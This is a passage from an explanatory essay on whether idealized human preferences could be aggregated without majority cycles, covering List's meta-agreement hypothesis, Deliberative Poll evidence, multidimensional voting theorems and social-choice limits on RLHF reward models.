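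### How a discussion might produce a line

List and colleagues find a hint of this idea in chapter VII of Arrow's 1951 book on his theorem. Even Riker, who used the theorem against the idea of a popular will, wrote in 1982 that majorities would not cycle if discussion and education gave voters a common view of the political dimension. He expected this only on minor issues. In 1992 the political theorist David Miller was more hopeful and suggested that deliberation could produce such a common view.

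List's *Two concepts of agreement* (2002) set out what became the standard version. He contrasted agreement on the best option with meta-agreement, which is agreement on what the choice is about, and thought meta-agreement was the more realistic aim. For example, two people may agree about what a new factory would do to a river and still disagree about whether the jobs are worth it. More talk may never settle that, but it may lead both to see the decision as a choice between jobs and the river. In 2003, John Dryzek and List added a reason to expect this. People who argue in public have to give reasons that others could accept, which limits how they can describe the choice.

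The hypothesis has three steps, which List and colleagues illustrate with a discussion about power stations. People first settle on a common way of looking at the choice, in this case as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Next, they agree on where each option lies on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. In the example, coal is at the cheap end, wind is at the clean end, and gas is between them. Finally, each person decides which point on this line is best and likes the other options less the farther they are from it.

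People who care mostly about the environment then rank the options wind, gas, coal. People who care mostly about cost rank them coal, gas, wind, and people who want a balance put gas first. Nobody puts gas last, so majority preferences cannot cycle.

List sees choosing the dimension as a question about values, placing the options on it as often a question of fact, and the last step as a matter of rationality. He expects the dimension to be the hardest to agree on. Some decisions may involve so many considerations, or such different priorities, that people cannot agree on how to look at the problem.

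List and colleagues point out that people could arrive at the same dimension by thinking separately, without talking to each other. They could also end up with single-peaked preferences without any meta-agreement, by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with. So if a discussion makes people's preferences single-peaked, that alone doesn't show that they now see the issue in the same way.

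### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

List and colleagues tested the hypothesis with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing materials and then meet for a weekend. They alternate between small-group discussions with neutral moderators and sessions where they question experts or policy makers. At the end they answer the same questions again.

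Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants, who ranked three to five options on each issue. The polls covered thirteen issues in total. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, which asked how to meet future demand, and three of these also asked about broader goals such as low cost and reliable supply. The others dealt with Australia's head of state, the future of the British monarchy and, in New Haven, Connecticut, the size of the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

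The researchers expected the largest effect on issues that people had not already discussed a great deal. They therefore grouped the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had received. The table shows the average proximity to single-peakedness, the share of people who fit the best line:

| Salience | Issues | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
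| Low | Six on electricity policy, one on revenue sharing | 48.6 per cent | 62.7 per cent | +14.1 |
| Moderate | Three on electricity goals | 30.8 per cent | 42.4 per cent | +11.6 |
| High | Airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 75.1 per cent | 74.5 per cent | −0.6 |
| All | Thirteen | 50.6 per cent | 60.7 per cent | +10.1 |

Revenue sharing showed the largest gain, from 52 to 80 per cent. Its four options have an obvious order: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. Most of the electricity issues also showed clear gains, although their options are harder to put in order.

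People fitted the line better after discussion, but not because they had come to agree on the best option. List and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two randomly drawn people have the same favourite. This index fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues. At SWEPCO, one of the Texas companies, 69 per cent of those with a clear favourite initially wanted new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, 51 per cent preferred energy conservation and 29 per cent wind or solar. The index fell from 0.52 to 0.37, while the share of people who fitted the best line rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Discussion gave people's disagreement more structure without reducing it, which is the opposite of what Elster described.

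Participants also learned a lot, with the average share of correct answers to knowledge questions rising by 22 percentage points. For the ten issues with such questions, List and colleagues compared the half of participants who knew more at the end of the weekend with the half who knew less. Proximity rose by 14.7 points in the better-informed half and 5.2 in the other, and the better-informed half gained more on every issue. This suggests that participants were doing more than copying politicians. It is weaker evidence that learning caused the gains, because people who learn a lot in a weekend probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as education or interest in politics.

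An experiment within the New Haven poll, reported by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in 2010, gives better evidence that the discussion itself mattered. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and revenue sharing second, and the other half did the reverse, so the researchers could see when people's rankings changed. In both halves, all or most of the gain on revenue sharing came while that half was discussing it. Reading the briefing materials at home, or simply taking part in a poll, cannot explain that timing.

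Some of the gains in Texas may have arisen simply because many participants made up their minds. Someone who ranks two options joint first has no single favourite, so she does not fit any line. In the SWEPCO poll, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite on electricity policy before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. The number who fitted the best line rose from 94 to 129, but their share of those with a single favourite fell from 63 to 58 per cent. On revenue sharing in New Haven, the number with a single favourite rose only from 120 to 130 out of 132, so this cannot explain the large gain there.

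Discussion also had few cycles to remove, since all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after it, although the winner changed on eight of them. If discussion protects against cycles, it does so by making them less likely in future cases. Even after a weekend of discussion, about 40 per cent of participants on average did not fit the best line, and the share who did was never above 81 per cent on any issue.

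### Why salient issues did not improve

The results on salient issues are a problem for anyone who hopes that longer reflection would bring people fully to a shared dimension. List and colleagues explain these results by diminishing returns. In their view, years of public debate about the monarchy had already achieved most of what a weekend of deliberation could.

The starting point of 75 per cent supports them less than it seems to, because these issues had only three options each, which made the minimum about two thirds. The salient issues started only about a quarter of the way from that minimum to 100 per cent, roughly the same as the issues that had received little attention. Any earlier effect of public debate in bringing people towards a common dimension was therefore small.

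The average also combines opposite changes in two groups. On the three salient issues, proximity rose by 8.1 points among better-informed participants and fell by 10.6 points among the others. In the Australian poll, it rose from 79 to 88 per cent among the better informed and fell from 86 to 68 per cent among the others.

List and colleagues trace the fall in Australia to a change in which line fitted the most people. Participants chose between a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament and keeping the Queen. The best-fitting line had the elected president in the middle at first, but the appointed president there after the weekend. Many of the less-informed participants kept rankings that fitted the old line while others moved to the new one, so fewer of them fitted any single line than before.

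So reflection can break up an existing pattern before it produces a better one. The better-informed Australians moved to the new line together, and more reflection might have moved the others there too. An extrapolation that stopped too early, or took some people further than others, could leave the profile less orderly than before.

### What people have to agree on

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that deliberation may make preferences more single-peaked. They doubt that meta-agreement explains this, because they think it requires people to agree on far more than its defenders suppose.

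One difficulty is that if people judged options by a single value, they would have nothing left to disagree about. If everyone judged power stations only by how clean they are, everyone would put wind first. People who prefer coal recommend it as the cheapest option, not as the dirtiest. For people to have different favourites along a shared line, there must therefore be two values, one for each end. Everyone has to accept that these are the two that matter and that options which do better on one do worse on the other.

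The two values also have to order the options in exactly opposite ways. If gas were dirtier than coal as well as more expensive, people who care mostly about the environment would put gas last, and their ranking would no longer fit the line from coal through gas to wind.

People must agree about such facts too, and disagreement about a single fact can be enough to cause a cycle. Suppose that everyone sees the choice of power station as a trade-off between cost and the environment, but some people believe that leaks make gas dirtier than coal:

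| Share of people | What they want and believe | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Want the cheapest power | Coal, gas, wind |
| 35 per cent | Want a balance and believe gas is much cleaner than coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| 25 per cent | Want the cleanest power and believe gas is dirtier than coal | Wind, coal, gas |

These rankings follow the same pattern as the three-group example, so majorities cycle. If the last group learned that gas is cleaner than coal, they would rank the options wind, gas, coal, and gas would beat both of the others. If they were right about the leaks, coal would be both cheaper and cleaner than gas. Everyone who cared only about cost and the environment would then rank coal above gas, and the cycle would also disappear.

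Ottonelli and Porello observe that many political disputes are about facts of this kind. Public discussion often fails to settle these disputes, which is a serious objection to relying on it. The objection is less serious for extrapolation, because everyone would know the correct answers under the "knew more" clause.

Better information will not so easily settle what people mean by their values. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of mandatory maternity leave, which can look egalitarian or deeply unequal depending on one's idea of gender equality. People with different ideas of equality could agree on all the policy's effects and still place it at different points on a scale from less to more equal.

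They also argue that meta-agreement leaves less room for pluralism than agreement about what to do. Feminists and liberals of several kinds have supported gender quotas, each to advance their own idea of an equal society. They could agree on the policy without agreeing on how to describe it. Meta-agreement would require all of them to see the issue in the same terms, and it would make anyone whose ranking did not fit those terms look irrational.

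Defenders can reply that majority rule needs only the right pattern of rankings. List himself says that meta-agreement is sufficient for single-peakedness but not necessary. An AI that combined people's rankings would not need a feminist and a liberal to have the same reasons for theirs, so they could keep their different outlooks.

However, this reply makes the hypothesis much less useful. If meta-agreement explains why rankings fit a line, the designers of an AI would have reason to expect single-peaked rankings before they run the extrapolation, even on questions nobody has yet studied. Without that explanation, they would have to assume that a pattern from thirteen issues, with at most five options each, also holds for all of humanity and every future it might choose.

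### When the middle is the worst option

The last step of the hypothesis is open to doubt even if people agree on a dimension and on where every option lies. The economist Jonathan Aldred objected in 2004 that someone can judge hair by its length and still prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between.

This can happen with public decisions too. The options for New Haven's airport have an obvious order, from ending passenger flights, to keeping the present service, to expanding it. Someone might reasonably think that a good airport is worth paying for and that having none at least saves money, while a small one costs a lot and serves few destinations. She ranks the middle option last, but her ranking is complete and transitive, and she understands which options involve more flights. Similarly, someone thinking about the long-term future might want humanity either to stay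 much as it is or to change completely, and regard every halfway stage as worse than both.

Ottonelli and Porello answer Aldred's example by saying that such a person is really using a different dimension. Perhaps she cares about how stylish hair looks rather than its length. Similarly, the critic of the small airport may care about value for money. That may well be true, but it makes the first step harder. If people count as sharing a dimension only when their rankings already fit it, we can't use their agreement about the dimension to predict that their rankings will fit.

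### Discussions that create cycles

People might also move closer to agreement without finding a common dimension, just by giving some weight to one another's opinions. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) simulates such discussions on a computer. Members of a group take turns announcing how they rank three options. After each announcement, the others can move part of the way towards the speaker's ranking. How far they move depends on their bias, a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight they give their own view.

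The simulated discussions tended to bring groups closer to a looser version of single-peakedness that allows ties. But when people were strongly biased towards their own views, discussion tended to create cycles.

In *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) repeated the simulations for rankings without ties. No cycles remained when the bias was below 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, even groups that began without a cycle could end up with one. This happened when the distance between two rankings was based on the number of pairs they order differently, but not under two other distance measures.

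We can see why by working through one case. If *b* is a person's bias, she adopts the ranking with the lowest value of

*b* × (distance from her own ranking)² + (1 − *b*) × (distance from the announced ranking)².

When the bias *b* is 0.8, people ranking three futures change their minds only if the speaker disagrees with them about all three pairs. Suppose someone ranks the futures K, W, L and hears the ranking L, W, K. Keeping her ranking gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Changing her mind about one pair gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is lower, so she does that. If the speaker had disagreed with her about only two pairs, keeping her ranking would give 0.8 and changing one pair would give 1.0, so she would keep it.

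When she moves, she swaps either her top two futures or her bottom two, which gives W, K, L or K, L, W. Together, these two rankings and the one she has just heard make majorities cycle. Suppose that all six possible rankings are equally common at the start, and that the first three speakers rank the futures L, W, K, then W, K, L, then K, L, W. Each speaker moves the people who hold the opposite ranking. The group ends up divided about equally among the speakers' three rankings, and nobody has a reason to move again. Majorities now cycle because the discussion has removed one ranking from each pair of opposites that cancelled each other out at the start.

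These simulations do not directly test List's hypothesis, because the simulated people exchange conclusions without giving reasons. As Sahrani points out, they have no view about the structure of the problem, so they cannot come to share one. The simulations do show that small concessions are not enough. Discussion also has to change how people see the options, or at least make them more willing to concede.

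Sahrani therefore built a second model, in which people discuss both their own opinions and where candidates stand on various policies. Each person repeatedly averages their views with those of people they trust. Rankings quickly became more single-peaked and cycles became rarer. But when Sahrani compared the model with 247 participants in America in One Room, a large deliberation experiment, assuming that nobody would change their mind predicted individuals' final opinions better than the model did. The simulated people's views also soon became much more alike than those of the real participants, and Sahrani concluded that the model is a bad approximation of human deliberation. Its more orderly rankings are therefore weak evidence about what real reflection would do.

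### From a weekend to an extrapolation

A Deliberative Poll resembles some parts of Yudkowsky's extrapolation much more than others, so we should consider his four clauses separately.

The evidence is most useful for "knew more". Participants learned relevant facts, and those who knew most by the end also moved furthest towards a shared dimension. Correct information should help people agree on where each option lies on that dimension, as in the example about gas leaks. It can also remove a trade-off. If wind turned out to be cheaper than coal as well as cleaner, people who cared only about cost and the environment would all prefer wind to coal.

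However, all the participants in a poll read the same briefing materials, which set out the arguments for and against each option. Those materials may have suggested a shared dimension as well as providing facts. An extrapolation would face the same difficulty, because it also has to present information in some form and order. Describing a future mainly in terms of liberty and security might lead people to compare futures on that dimension, while an equally accurate description in terms of wealth and equality might lead them to use another. Whoever chose the descriptions could then influence the result without saying anything false.

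A weekend of deliberation provides only a little evidence about "thought faster". List and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of thinking and learning in their data. They expect more deliberation to keep bringing people closer to a single line, with diminishing gains, but they could test this only indirectly, by comparing salient issues with less salient ones. Yudkowsky's clause could mean years of additional thought. The closest thing to that in the polls is the long public debate about subjects such as the monarchy, which had left people about a quarter of the way to a common line.

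The polls did not test the clause "were more the people we wished we were". Moderators gave participants a chance to hear other views, but nobody tried to make them kinder, braver or less prejudiced. There is some reason to worry about this clause in particular. In the LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that it would make people disagree more.

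Armstrong imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their ideologies predict little about how they treat their neighbours, since any of them might be rude or compassionate, but more about how they vote and which charities they support. Ideology would matter most if each of them could redesign the universe, and one person's paradise would often be another's hell. Extrapolation is about people's ideals for the distant future, where their differences are greatest and daily life moderates them least. Armstrong concludes that coherence becomes harder the more we extrapolate.

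One commenter on the post suggested that extrapolation could predict how people would react to particular situations they had lived through, rather than ask them for abstract ideals. Their ordinary habits and sympathies would then have more influence. Another commenter expected people with different ideals to compromise, as they have increasingly done in the past. A third objected that social life mainly makes people behave alike, and that their values converge much more slowly. If that is right, the similarity Armstrong sees in everyday conduct may not last once people can have whatever future they want.

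Armstrong's argument is stronger against unanimity than against a shared dimension. The Texas polls show that people's preferences can move apart while their rankings become more orderly, and extrapolation could have the same effect. But one of Armstrong's four people cares about obedience to God, another about total happiness, and the other two about equality and liberty. It is hard to see which single trade-off could order all their ideal futures, so his example makes the first step of List's hypothesis look especially difficult.

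He suggests reversing the procedure by first combining humanity's actual wishes into one coherent volition and then extrapolating that. This would avoid any divergence that extrapolation causes. But it would also combine people's preferences, factual mistakes included, before reflection had made those preferences more orderly, so it would do nothing to avoid Arrow's theorem.

Yudkowsky's last clause, "had grown up farther together", sounds most like a Deliberative Poll. But the polls put randomly chosen people from one region or country into mixed groups with trained moderators. List mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that discussion among like-minded people can push different groups further apart. The effect of growing up together could therefore depend on who grows up with whom, and the clause does not specify that.

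The order in which people speak may also matter. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a version of the 2021 model to compare the effect of speaking early with that of having the most influential opinion. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, in 35 to 37 per cent of simulations. For people who neither spoke first nor had the most influential opinion, the figure was about 8 per cent. Speaking first was a bigger advantage than having the most influential opinion in all but very small groups.

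The simulated people did not have the usual lapses of memory or attention, so making people more rational would not necessarily remove this advantage. Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that the first speakers often had more influence when people moved further towards a common line. A system that simulated humanity growing up together could repeat the process with people meeting in many different orders. If they arrived at the same line every time, that would be good evidence that it did not depend on who spoke first. If they arrived at different lines, majority rule might produce a consistent ranking within each run, but the system would still need a way to choose between the runs.

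## What if people share several values but weigh them differently?

The line from cheap power stations to clean ones rested on a trade-off between two values. Many decisions involve more than two. Suppose extrapolation leads everyone to agree that liberty, welfare and knowledge all matter, that more of each is better, and that three possible futures would score as follows:

| Future | Liberty | Welfare | Knowledge |
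|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three people accept every number in this table but give priority to different values. The person who puts liberty first ranks the futures x, z, y. The one who puts welfare first ranks them y, x, z, and the one who puts knowledge first ranks them z, y, x. Two of the three then prefer y to x, two prefer x to z, and two prefer z to y. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though nobody is wrong about the facts and all three care about the same values.

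The differences in weight can be tiny. Each future scores 6 in total, so someone who weighed the three values equally would be indifferent. Weights of 34 per cent on liberty and 33 per cent on each of the others produce the ranking x, z, y, with totals of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99. A cycle among people so close to indifferent seems hardly to matter, but that judgment depends on the strength of their preferences, which their rankings do not record.

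With only two values, this kind of cycle cannot occur if people add up weighted scores. Each person's outlook is then described by one number, the weight on liberty, with the rest going to welfare. As that weight rises from zero to 100 per cent, the preference between any two futures switches at most once. If we line up an odd number of people by weight, those who prefer one future to another therefore all stand at the same end, and any majority includes the person in the middle. The majority ranking is therefore the median person's ranking. A third value adds a second weight, and there is then usually no median person.

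### Why a stable choice needs symmetry

A powerful AI could adjust most features of the world by degrees, so it would have far more than three futures to choose from. Social choice theorists model the options as points in a space. In the simplest version, each person has an ideal point and prefers futures closer to it. If the space is a line, the median ideal point beats every other point in a majority vote. In two or more dimensions, usually no point beats or ties with every other.

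In 1967, the economist Charles Plott found the exact condition for a point to be stable against small moves. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates it. The condition applies when the number of people is finite, their preferences are smooth, and the point is the ideal of at most one person. The point is then stable if and only if everyone whose ideal is elsewhere can be paired so that the directions in which the two members of each pair would most like to move are exactly opposite.

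Suppose one person's ideal is in the centre of a map and four others have ideals one unit to the north, south, east and west. The centre is stable, meaning no other point beats it in a majority vote, because any move away from it pleases at most one of the north-south pair and one of the east-west pair, which is two votes out of five. If the eastern person's ideal shifts a tenth of a unit north, the centre is no longer stable. A short step north and very slightly west brings the northern, eastern and western people closer to their ideals, so it wins by three votes to two. No other point is stable either. With an odd number of people, a stable point has to be somebody's ideal, and the other four ideals are on the edge of the group, where a majority would prefer to move inward.

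For very large populations, McKelvey and colleagues similarly proved that a point is stable only if as many people want to move from it in any given range of directions as in the opposite range. They concluded that stable points would be "a rare event". Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, had found that when options vary along several dimensions, even a very modest variety of tastes violates the usual conditions for avoiding majority cycles. He thought that for most purposes those conditions were probably not much weaker than complete unanimity.

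When a balanced centre does exist and people care only about distance from their ideals, a majority prefers whichever of two futures is nearer to the centre. Majority voting then gives a full and consistent ranking, not only a top choice.

Exact balance is also unnecessary if enough people share the same ideal, as McKelvey and colleagues point out. In the example with five people, adding two more at the centre would make the centre stable again, because the four who don't want to move north would outvote the three who do. Suppose extrapolation led 10 per cent of humanity to exactly the same ideal. No majority would leave that point unless, among everyone else, supporters of a move outnumbered opponents by more than 10 per cent of humanity. So convergence can help well before everyone agrees, but only if people converge on a point that is already fairly central.

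### Where a chain of votes can lead

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that without a stable point, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point in the space to almost any other. He assumed only that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide, even over a small region.

A case with three people shows how such a chain works. Suppose two numbers describe each future, say how far people alter themselves and how far they spread into space. Ann's ideal is (10, 10), Ben's is (20, 10) and Cara's is (10, 20). They start at (14, 14), and someone proposes three changes in turn. The table gives the square of each person's distance from their ideal, so lower numbers are better:

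| Future | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 14) | 32 | 52 | 52 | |
| (7, 14) | 25 | 185 | 45 | Ann and Cara |
| (7, 7) | 18 | 178 | 178 | Ann and Ben |
| (22, 22) | 288 | 148 | 148 | Ben and Cara |

Each change wins by two votes to one, yet all three people like the final result less than the future they started with. Each change moves the future almost to its mirror image across the line through two people's ideals. Those two people end up slightly closer to what they want, while the third can end up much worse off.

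In the three-group example, whoever set the order of the votes could choose among three futures. Here that person could choose almost any future, including, as McKelvey notes, one that everybody likes less than some alternative. The chain requires people to vote for whichever of two options they prefer without looking ahead. An AI that compared futures two at a time using people's true rankings would meet this condition. Keeping only the options that can reach all the others through majority votes wouldn't help, because nearly every option would qualify. Requiring more than a bare majority would make such chains harder to build.

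According to Fiorina and Shepsle's *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1980), some political scientists thought these results made a science of politics impossible, while others were more optimistic.

*Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, gives good reasons for the calmer view. It measures how far a group is from having a stable centre by the size of the group's "yolk". To find the yolk, take every line that has at least half of the ideals on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all of these lines. If they all meet at one point, the yolk is that point. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to steer the votes, and it is much easier to steer them towards the centre than away from it. Feld and colleagues therefore expect plausible sequences of votes to end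 somewhere in the middle. Ann, Ben and Cara's votes led away from the centre only because somebody proposed a jump from (7, 7) to (22, 22). An AI that compared futures in no particular order might never cause this, but somebody who controlled the order and wanted a particular outcome could.

Voting on one dimension at a time also prevents these chains. Shepsle studied such rules in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). The three ideals are 10, 20 and 10 on the first number and 10, 10 and 20 on the second, so the median is 10 on both. The result, (10, 10), is stable as long as nobody may propose changing both numbers together. It is Ann's ideal, but Ben and Cara would both prefer (14, 14).

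The result depends on how someone divides the question. If the three people vote on the sum of the two numbers and then on the difference, the medians are 30 and 0, which gives (15, 15) instead. Either pair of numbers fully describes each future, so whoever chooses the dimensions has some of the power that this procedure takes from whoever orders the votes.

### Would more altruistic people still disagree?

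Conflicts of interest produce cycles as easily as differences in values do. Suppose three people divide 100 units of a resource, and each wants as much as possible. The division (50, 50, 0) loses to (0, 60, 40), because the second and third people both gain. That division loses to (30, 0, 70), which the first and third prefer, and (30, 0, 70) loses to (50, 50, 0), which the first and second prefer. A majority can defeat any division, because there is always someone whose share the other two could split.

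Extrapolation might make people less selfish, especially through the clause "were more the people we wished we were". Whether this removes the cycle depends on the form their altruism takes. Suppose each person values a unit for somebody else at 90 per cent of a unit for herself. A share of 50 is then worth 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95 to her, and a share of 60 is worth 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96. She still prefers the larger share, because the total is always 100. Everyone's ranking, and therefore the cycle, stays the same until people value others' units exactly as much as their own, when they become indifferent between all divisions.

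Concern for the worst off has more effect. Suppose each person gives a weight of *a* to the smallest share and 1 − *a* to her own. An equal split is then worth 33⅓ to everyone. If *a* is less than one third, two people can still gain by taking 50 units each and leaving the third with nothing, because 50(1 − *a*) is more than 33⅓. If *a* is greater than one third, no other division is better for two people at once, and the equal split beats all the others. Majorities still cycle among the three unequal divisions, because the smallest share is zero in each of them, but an AI that only had to choose one division could ignore that cycle.

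The equal split wins because all three people have the same idea of fairness. But idealized people might disagree about whether shares should be equal or depend on need or effort. Their altruism would then turn a conflict of interest into a conflict of values, like the one over x, y and z. The three people in that example could all be perfect altruists who disagree only about what is best for humanity.

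Caring about other people's lives can create conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Amartya Sen's example of Lewd and Prude, who must settle which of them, if either, reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read it, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object. But Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and Prude would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Suppose society lets each man decide about his own reading and also respects unanimous preferences. It must then rank Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, because Lewd decides that, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it, because Prude decides that. It must also rank Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, because both men prefer that, which completes a cycle. One response is to require tolerant preferences, so extrapolation might have to make people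 less meddlesome as well as kinder.

### Rules other than majority voting

Arrow's theorem limits how well any other rule could handle these disagreements, even in the case of x, y and z. Weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent on liberty, welfare and knowledge give the ranking x, z, y, and weights of 50, 40 and 10 give x, y, z. Rotating the same weights among the three values produces the other four possible rankings. People who agree about values and facts can therefore rank these futures in any order, so any rule that satisfies social ordering, weak Pareto and independence must let one person decide between them.

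In 1979, Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved the result about balanced packages of public goods that Le Breton and Weymark's survey covers. For example, one package might have one park and five clinics, another two of each, and a third five parks and one clinic. Someone who cares a great deal about balance ranks the balanced package first. Someone who cares only slightly about balance ranks it last, because it has four facilities and the others have six. Someone who cares mainly about parks, or mainly about clinics, ranks it in the middle. Reasonable people could hold any of the six possible rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to these three packages, and one person controls the group's ranking of them. That person must also control the next set of three that overlaps with this one, and a chain of such sets extends their control to the rest of the packages.

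If people share two values and add them up with different weights, their preferences avoid the theorem for much the same reason that single-peaked preferences do. Single-peaked preferences let us order the options along a line, and two shared values let us order the people along one, by the relative weight they give each value. After extrapolation, people's preferences would need to be alike in some specific way like these, and sharing the same values is not enough once there are three or more.

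### One set of weights for everyone

Developers of language models already have to combine the views of people who weigh things differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that if people disagree because they have different values, fitting one reward model to all of them is a way of aggregating their preferences.

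*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that closely resembles the example with x, y and z. Each answer has fixed numerical features, and each person ranks answers by a weighted sum of those features, using their own weights. The reward model must also be a weighted sum of the features, with one set of weights for everyone.

That requirement is a constraint Arrow did not impose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple case. If three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no weight puts the middle one first, even if most people would.

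Developers usually choose the weights that minimize a loss. Each time a person prefers answer A to answer B, the standard Bradley–Terry loss adds log(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), where *r* is the model's score. This penalty shrinks as A's score rises relative to B's. If the model could give each answer any score, minimizing the loss would rank the answers by their Borda counts. That ranking violates independence but respects unanimous preferences.

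Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee no longer holds when the score must be a weighted sum. The trained model can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A. It can also contradict a consistent majority ranking that some set of weights could reproduce. Both failures occur for a broad class of convex losses, including the standard one. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

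Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that something similar can happen with only one person. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.1 to one feature and 1 to another, and compares the answers a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). Their totals are 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so she ranks them a, c, b. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far from the other answers on the first feature, while b and c are almost identical. If a model's weights have a fixed overall size, its loss is therefore lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature. The model then scores c slightly below b, which reverses her ranking of the two. With several people, disagreements limit the size of the weights in much the same way, because a model with very large weights would be badly wrong about somebody.

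Developers could fit the model to majority preferences instead of individual ones. Ge and colleagues proved that this recovers the majority ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and some set of weights produces it. But any rule that uses only majority preferences and must produce a weighted sum will sometimes override a unanimous preference.

They therefore designed a rule that satisfies both. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most wins among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule still cannot satisfy independence. In the example with x, y and z, each future beats exactly one other, so all three tie and an arbitrary tie-break decides the order.

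Nasipuri and colleagues asked how far the scores would have to depart from a weighted sum to respect unanimous and majority preferences. They adjusted each answer's score separately and found the smallest total adjustment needed, leaving out some majority preferences when majorities cycle. These adjustments exist only for answers that people have already compared, so a new answer's score comes from the weighted sum alone. The researchers therefore also fitted a weighted sum with a penalty for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset, this reduced violations by 16 per cent compared with standard training.

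Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on their parameters. They expect the same of deeper networks. The voters in their version can be principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a trained model could rank an answer above one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

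Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the comparisons. If the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features equally, and the two answers are always the same distance apart, standard training of a weighted sum respects unanimity, provided at least two voters differ. Equal coverage is not enough if the distances vary. Even when both conditions hold, the model can contradict the majority, though they doubt that this is always a fault. A rule that always followed the majority would switch entirely from one group's weights to another's as the first group's share fell from 51 to 49 per cent, and a mixture of the two sets of weights may be better.

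In one respect, an AI working with extrapolated volitions could meet these conditions more easily than today's developers can, because it could compare any futures it chose, while developers must rely on the answers that people happened to see. But whether the comparisons cover all directions equally depends on the scale used for each value. If the designers doubled the scale for liberty and left welfare and knowledge alone, an even set of comparisons would become uneven, and the trained weights could change. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether there is a meaningful standard for choosing the scales.

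## Does measuring strength of preference solve the problem?

If an AI could measure how strongly each idealized person wants each future, it could add up the strengths and compare the totals, which can never form a cycle. But adding up scores requires deciding how large one person's scores can be relative to another's. Using only people's rankings avoids that decision by treating people who are almost indifferent between x, y and z like people with passionate convictions.

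### A unit of preference in the brain

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), imagined that extrapolation had brought people's beliefs together but not their preferences. He wanted the AI to combine those preferences under conditions close to Arrow's. He thought this was possible only if preferences are cardinal, meaning that they show how much someone prefers one option to another. Since Vilfredo Pareto, some economists had doubted that such preferences have any natural unit. Muehlhauser believed neuroscientists had found one in action potentials per second, the rate at which neurons fire.

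Some commenters doubted the neuroscience. Kaj Sotala suspected that it oversimplified a very complex system. Scott Alexander worried that the firing rates measure something closer to "wanting", while CEV should start from something closer to "approving". For example, Fred's hatred of Steve might produce very strong signals in his brain even though he would disown the desire to kill Steve.

Wei Dai's objection holds even if the neuroscience is right. He pointed out that modern economists already tend to work with cardinal preferences, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Economists measure the strength of these preferences from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann prefers future L to W and W to K, and is indifferent between getting W for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of L and a 10 per cent chance of K. W is then nine tenths of the way from K to L for her. Scoring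 L, W and K as 1, 0.9 and 0 fits her choices, but so does 100, 90 and 0, or 15, 14 and 5, because the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

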